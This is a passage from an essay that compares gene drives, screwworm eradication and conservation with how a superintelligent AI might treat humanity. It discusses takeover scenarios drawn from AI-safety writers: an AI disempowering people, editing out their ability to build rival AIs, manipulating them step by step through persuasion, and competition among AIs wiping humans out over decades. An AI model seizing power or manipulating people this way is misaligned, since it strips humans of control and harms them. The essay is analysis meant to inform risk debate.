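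A *gene drive* could change that. An animal normally passes any one copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. The share of gene copies without the drive is squared in every generation if the copying always works, carriers suffer no harm, and animals mate at random. If scientists released enough mosquitoes for 1 percent of the copies to carry the drive, the share without it would fall from 99 percent to about 0.6 percent (0.99⁵¹²) after nine generations, which take less than a year. In principle, a single release could edit a whole species, though real populations are scattered and can evolve resistance.

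The New World screwworm, one of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples, is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and sometimes people. The American government has spent decades trying to get rid of it, and nobody seems to be trying to make it gentler. The government breeds flies, sterilises them with radiation and releases them. A female normally mates only once, so if her mate is sterile she leaves no young. Polansek and Schlitz (2026) recount in *US tests GMO flies in rush to fight flesh-eating livestock pest* that this method cleared the United States of screwworms by 1966.

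The government and its partners then maintained a permanent barrier of sterile flies in eastern Panama rather than eradicating the species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm*. The fly remained in South America, broke through the barrier from 2023 and reached a calf in Texas in June 2026. By November the United States had more than 100 cases, according to Bureaucracy Times' *After Screwworm Breaches U.S. Defenses, Federal Agencies Confront the Promise and Perils* (2026).

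The government's new tool against the screwworm is NovoFly, a strain engineered to produce only males. USDA APHIS (2026), which runs the releases, says that radiation will still sterilise every fly, so the altered genes will not spread in the wild. NovoFly is not a gene drive, and gene drives against the screwworm remain experimental. MIT Media Lab's *Uruguay wants to use gene drives to eradicate devastating screwworms* describes a team with a $450,000 grant preparing for trials in laboratory cages, and Colossal Biosciences proposed its own drive after the fly returned to Texas.

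*Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of 19 ethicists and scientists, concluded that deliberate extinction is acceptable "only extremely rarely". Most of the group were willing to make an exception for the screwworm, although one of the 19 had helped develop NovoFly. By full extinction they meant eradication everywhere except in holding facilities, so a few screwworms might survive in captivity. People would then be keeping the animal in captivity because they wanted it gone from its habitat, not because the habitat cost too much to protect.

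Kaebnick and colleagues were more cautious about eliminating other unpopular animals. They knew of nobody, including themselves, who would accept more than a negligible risk of wiping out rats or house mice worldwide to save island birds. They also did not endorse eliminating the mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa, though the disease kills more than half a million people a year. Four of the group explain in the Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* that doctors and scientists can attack the malaria parasite directly, but nobody can relieve the suffering that screwworms cause without removing the screwworms.

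One way to attack the parasite is to edit the mosquito, and this is the closest real case to what Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) describes local mosquitoes given genes that strongly inhibited malaria parasites taken from infected children. The genes make substances found in frogs and honeybees, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*. As a precaution, the researchers split the drive between two strains, so the antimalarial genes in one strain spread only when the other supplies a DNA-cutting enzyme. The mosquitoes have not left the laboratory. Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive* (2026) says that all gene-drive research is still in the laboratory and that the consortium hopes to begin field trials by 2030.

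Politics may delay that. In August 2025, Target Malaria released a small number of modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive in Burkina Faso. The authorities suspended the work a week later and ended the whole project within days, according to MESA's *Target Malaria Ac(PMB) trial support*. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* criticizes some campaigners for describing the risks of gene drives vividly but not the risks of doing nothing.

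People have been slow to edit wild species even when it might save many human lives. This only slightly weakens the claim that people readily remake whatever they dislike, because much of their reluctance comes from fear of unexpected effects and distrust of the people doing the editing. A superintelligence could predict the effects better, and regulators could not stop it.

The mosquito and screwworm projects also have a narrower aim than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Researchers want to remove traits that harm people or livestock, not make nature more pleasant to contemplate. The Hastings Center essay doubts that people owe wild animals the same relief from suffering that they owe their own. If an AI's aim were similarly narrow, it might remove whatever made humans dangerous to it, such as the ability to build a rival AI, and leave music and loneliness alone. People would probably mind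 that less than losing music, although the AI might also have to remove much of their curiosity and ambition.

### Species and persons

A conservation programme succeeds if the population survives. Copenhagen Zoo could kill a healthy giraffe without harming its programme because the giraffe's relatives carried the same genes. Doctors and courts, by contrast, try to protect particular people, whether or not their relatives carry the same genes.

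An AI that cared about humans as a species might be satisfied with keeping a few thousand people, fewer than one in a million of those now alive. If it cared about each person instead, it would see almost no value in keeping so few.

An AI that cared only about the human species might not need to keep today's people alive. A comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* says an extremely stingy AI could let everyone die and restart humanity when convenient. It would make new people from genetic data and raise the first of them among AIs pretending to be human. It would teach them human culture from archives of the internet, much as zoos used recordings to help teach young honeyeaters to sing.

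Most human writing about people concerns individuals, so an AI that learned its concern from that writing might well care about individuals too. The conservation record would then be too pessimistic a guide. But concern for individuals can also be dangerous. Kaebnick and colleagues concluded that they could accept the extinction of the screwworm mainly because of the suffering it causes individual cattle. An AI that cared about each person's happiness might remove grief from everyone, including people who would rather grieve.

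Unlike screwworms, people could object to that. Some Nubians won a vote on where they would live, and the Hongana Manyawa's relatives have made mining on Halmahera harder. Both had some leverage over governments or companies, whereas people under an all-powerful AI could rely only on the AI's willingness to listen. Soares also worries that human wishes are inconsistent. People might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. A persuasive AI could lead them to that result while respecting their stated wishes at every step.

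### Wealth, training and the origins of the concern

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a technologically mature AI would lack the reason people have for treating farm animals badly. People want meat, milk and eggs from the animals, and the suffering is a by-product, whereas the AI would need nothing from humans. It would also be far richer than any state, and could protect humans at a smaller sacrifice than most conservation requires. But its wealth would let it edit humans as easily as protect them, and it would have no voters, courts or neighbouring countries to restrain it.

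Training on human writing could also make an AI either more or less likely to care about humans. An AI reads a great deal in praise of national parks and human rights, but it also reads about conquest, slavery and pest control. It could learn what people mean by kindness without becoming kind. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that picking up odd values from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps the result of peer pressure and a tribal past. They add that an AI that absorbed values from every idea it met would care about Hell as much as Heaven, unless something inclined it towards the ideas people speak of fondly. Developers try to give AIs that inclination, and Christiano's case requires only that a trace of it last.

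Evolution and politics produced much of the conservation record, but an AI's motives would not come from either. Evolution probably partly explains people's fondness for large-eyed mammals and their disgust at maggots. Kaebnick and colleagues suspect that a dislike of parasites influences judgements about which species may die out, and cite keepers' removal of lice from condors as an example. An AI might feel no disgust, or be disgusted by something no human has ever noticed, so nobody can say whether humans would be among the species it favoured or the ones it was willing to lose.

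Politics has both helped and harmed wildlife. Lawsuits and the Endangered Species Act forced the American government to spend billions on salmon that few officials would have chosen to save, while loggers and power companies won exemptions. A single AI would face no lobbies on either side. Its choices should therefore follow its preferences more closely than any government's do, which benefits humans only if those preferences are good.

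### Whether a mild concern would last

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity will probably survive the arrival of superintelligence and live well, but never again have much power. Most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk. If training gives AIs about that much concern for humans, they will set aside a small share of resources for them and manage it extremely well. The essay still regards this as a great loss, because humans would get only a tiny share of the roughly four billion reachable galaxies, and no human could ever grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge.

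Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of future a terrarium. They think it would waste the universe, and that even a terrarium of happy people is unlikely. One commenter on the essay thought the outcome was fragile because humans would die out if AIs cared slightly less, and would get a real share of power if AIs cared slightly more. The margin looks wider on Greenblatt's figures. Sparing the Earth would take about a billionth of an AI's resources, while giving humans 1 percent of everything would take ten million times as much. An AI whose concern fell anywhere between those levels could leave humans alive and comfortable without giving them much power.

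Raemon's *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes a less hopeful forecast from similar assumptions. It supposes that the first superintelligent AIs are somewhat nice, that defences against dangerous AIs work at first, and that everyone agrees to leave the Earth as a protected zone. Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, considers these assumptions unrealistically optimistic, but guesses that even if they held, most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years later. They might die, be uploaded with doubtful consent, or have to change themselves beyond recognition to keep up.

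The cause would be competition among many AIs. Digital minds are easy to copy and alter, and at least one line of them will probably try to take as much as it can. While the solar system still has unused resources, the nicer AIs can leave the Earth alone without falling behind. Once those resources run out, AIs that devote none to humans will have an advantage. Suppose a greedy group starts with a millionth of all AI resources and increases its share of them by growing 10 percent a month, while the others grow by 5 percent. It would catch up with all the others combined in about 25 years. AIs might think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so their values would also have a very long time to change.

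Raemon describes feeling this pressure in Factorio, a video game about building factories on an alien planet. When the only oil in sight lay under a colony of native creatures, Raemon went to some trouble to find oil elsewhere to avoid harming them, but later felt tempted to destroy another colony that kept attacking a mine. A game is poor evidence, as Raemon acknowledges, but there are real examples in history. The United States took most of Native Americans' land and, once it was secure from coast to coast, gave some back, though not particularly good land. Oman's oryx reserve also lasted only until the country wanted to look for oil there.

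AIs that foresaw this could agree to prevent it, and Raemon accepts that a permanent safeguard would solve the problem. But they would have to create it while the AIs that still cared about humans were strong enough to enforce it, and even a year's delay might be too long. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* reaches a more hopeful conclusion because it assumes that AIs will be competent enough to keep their descendants' values from drifting. If one AI held all the power from the start, no rival could outgrow it, but it would still have to preserve its slight concern for humans each time it redesigned itself.
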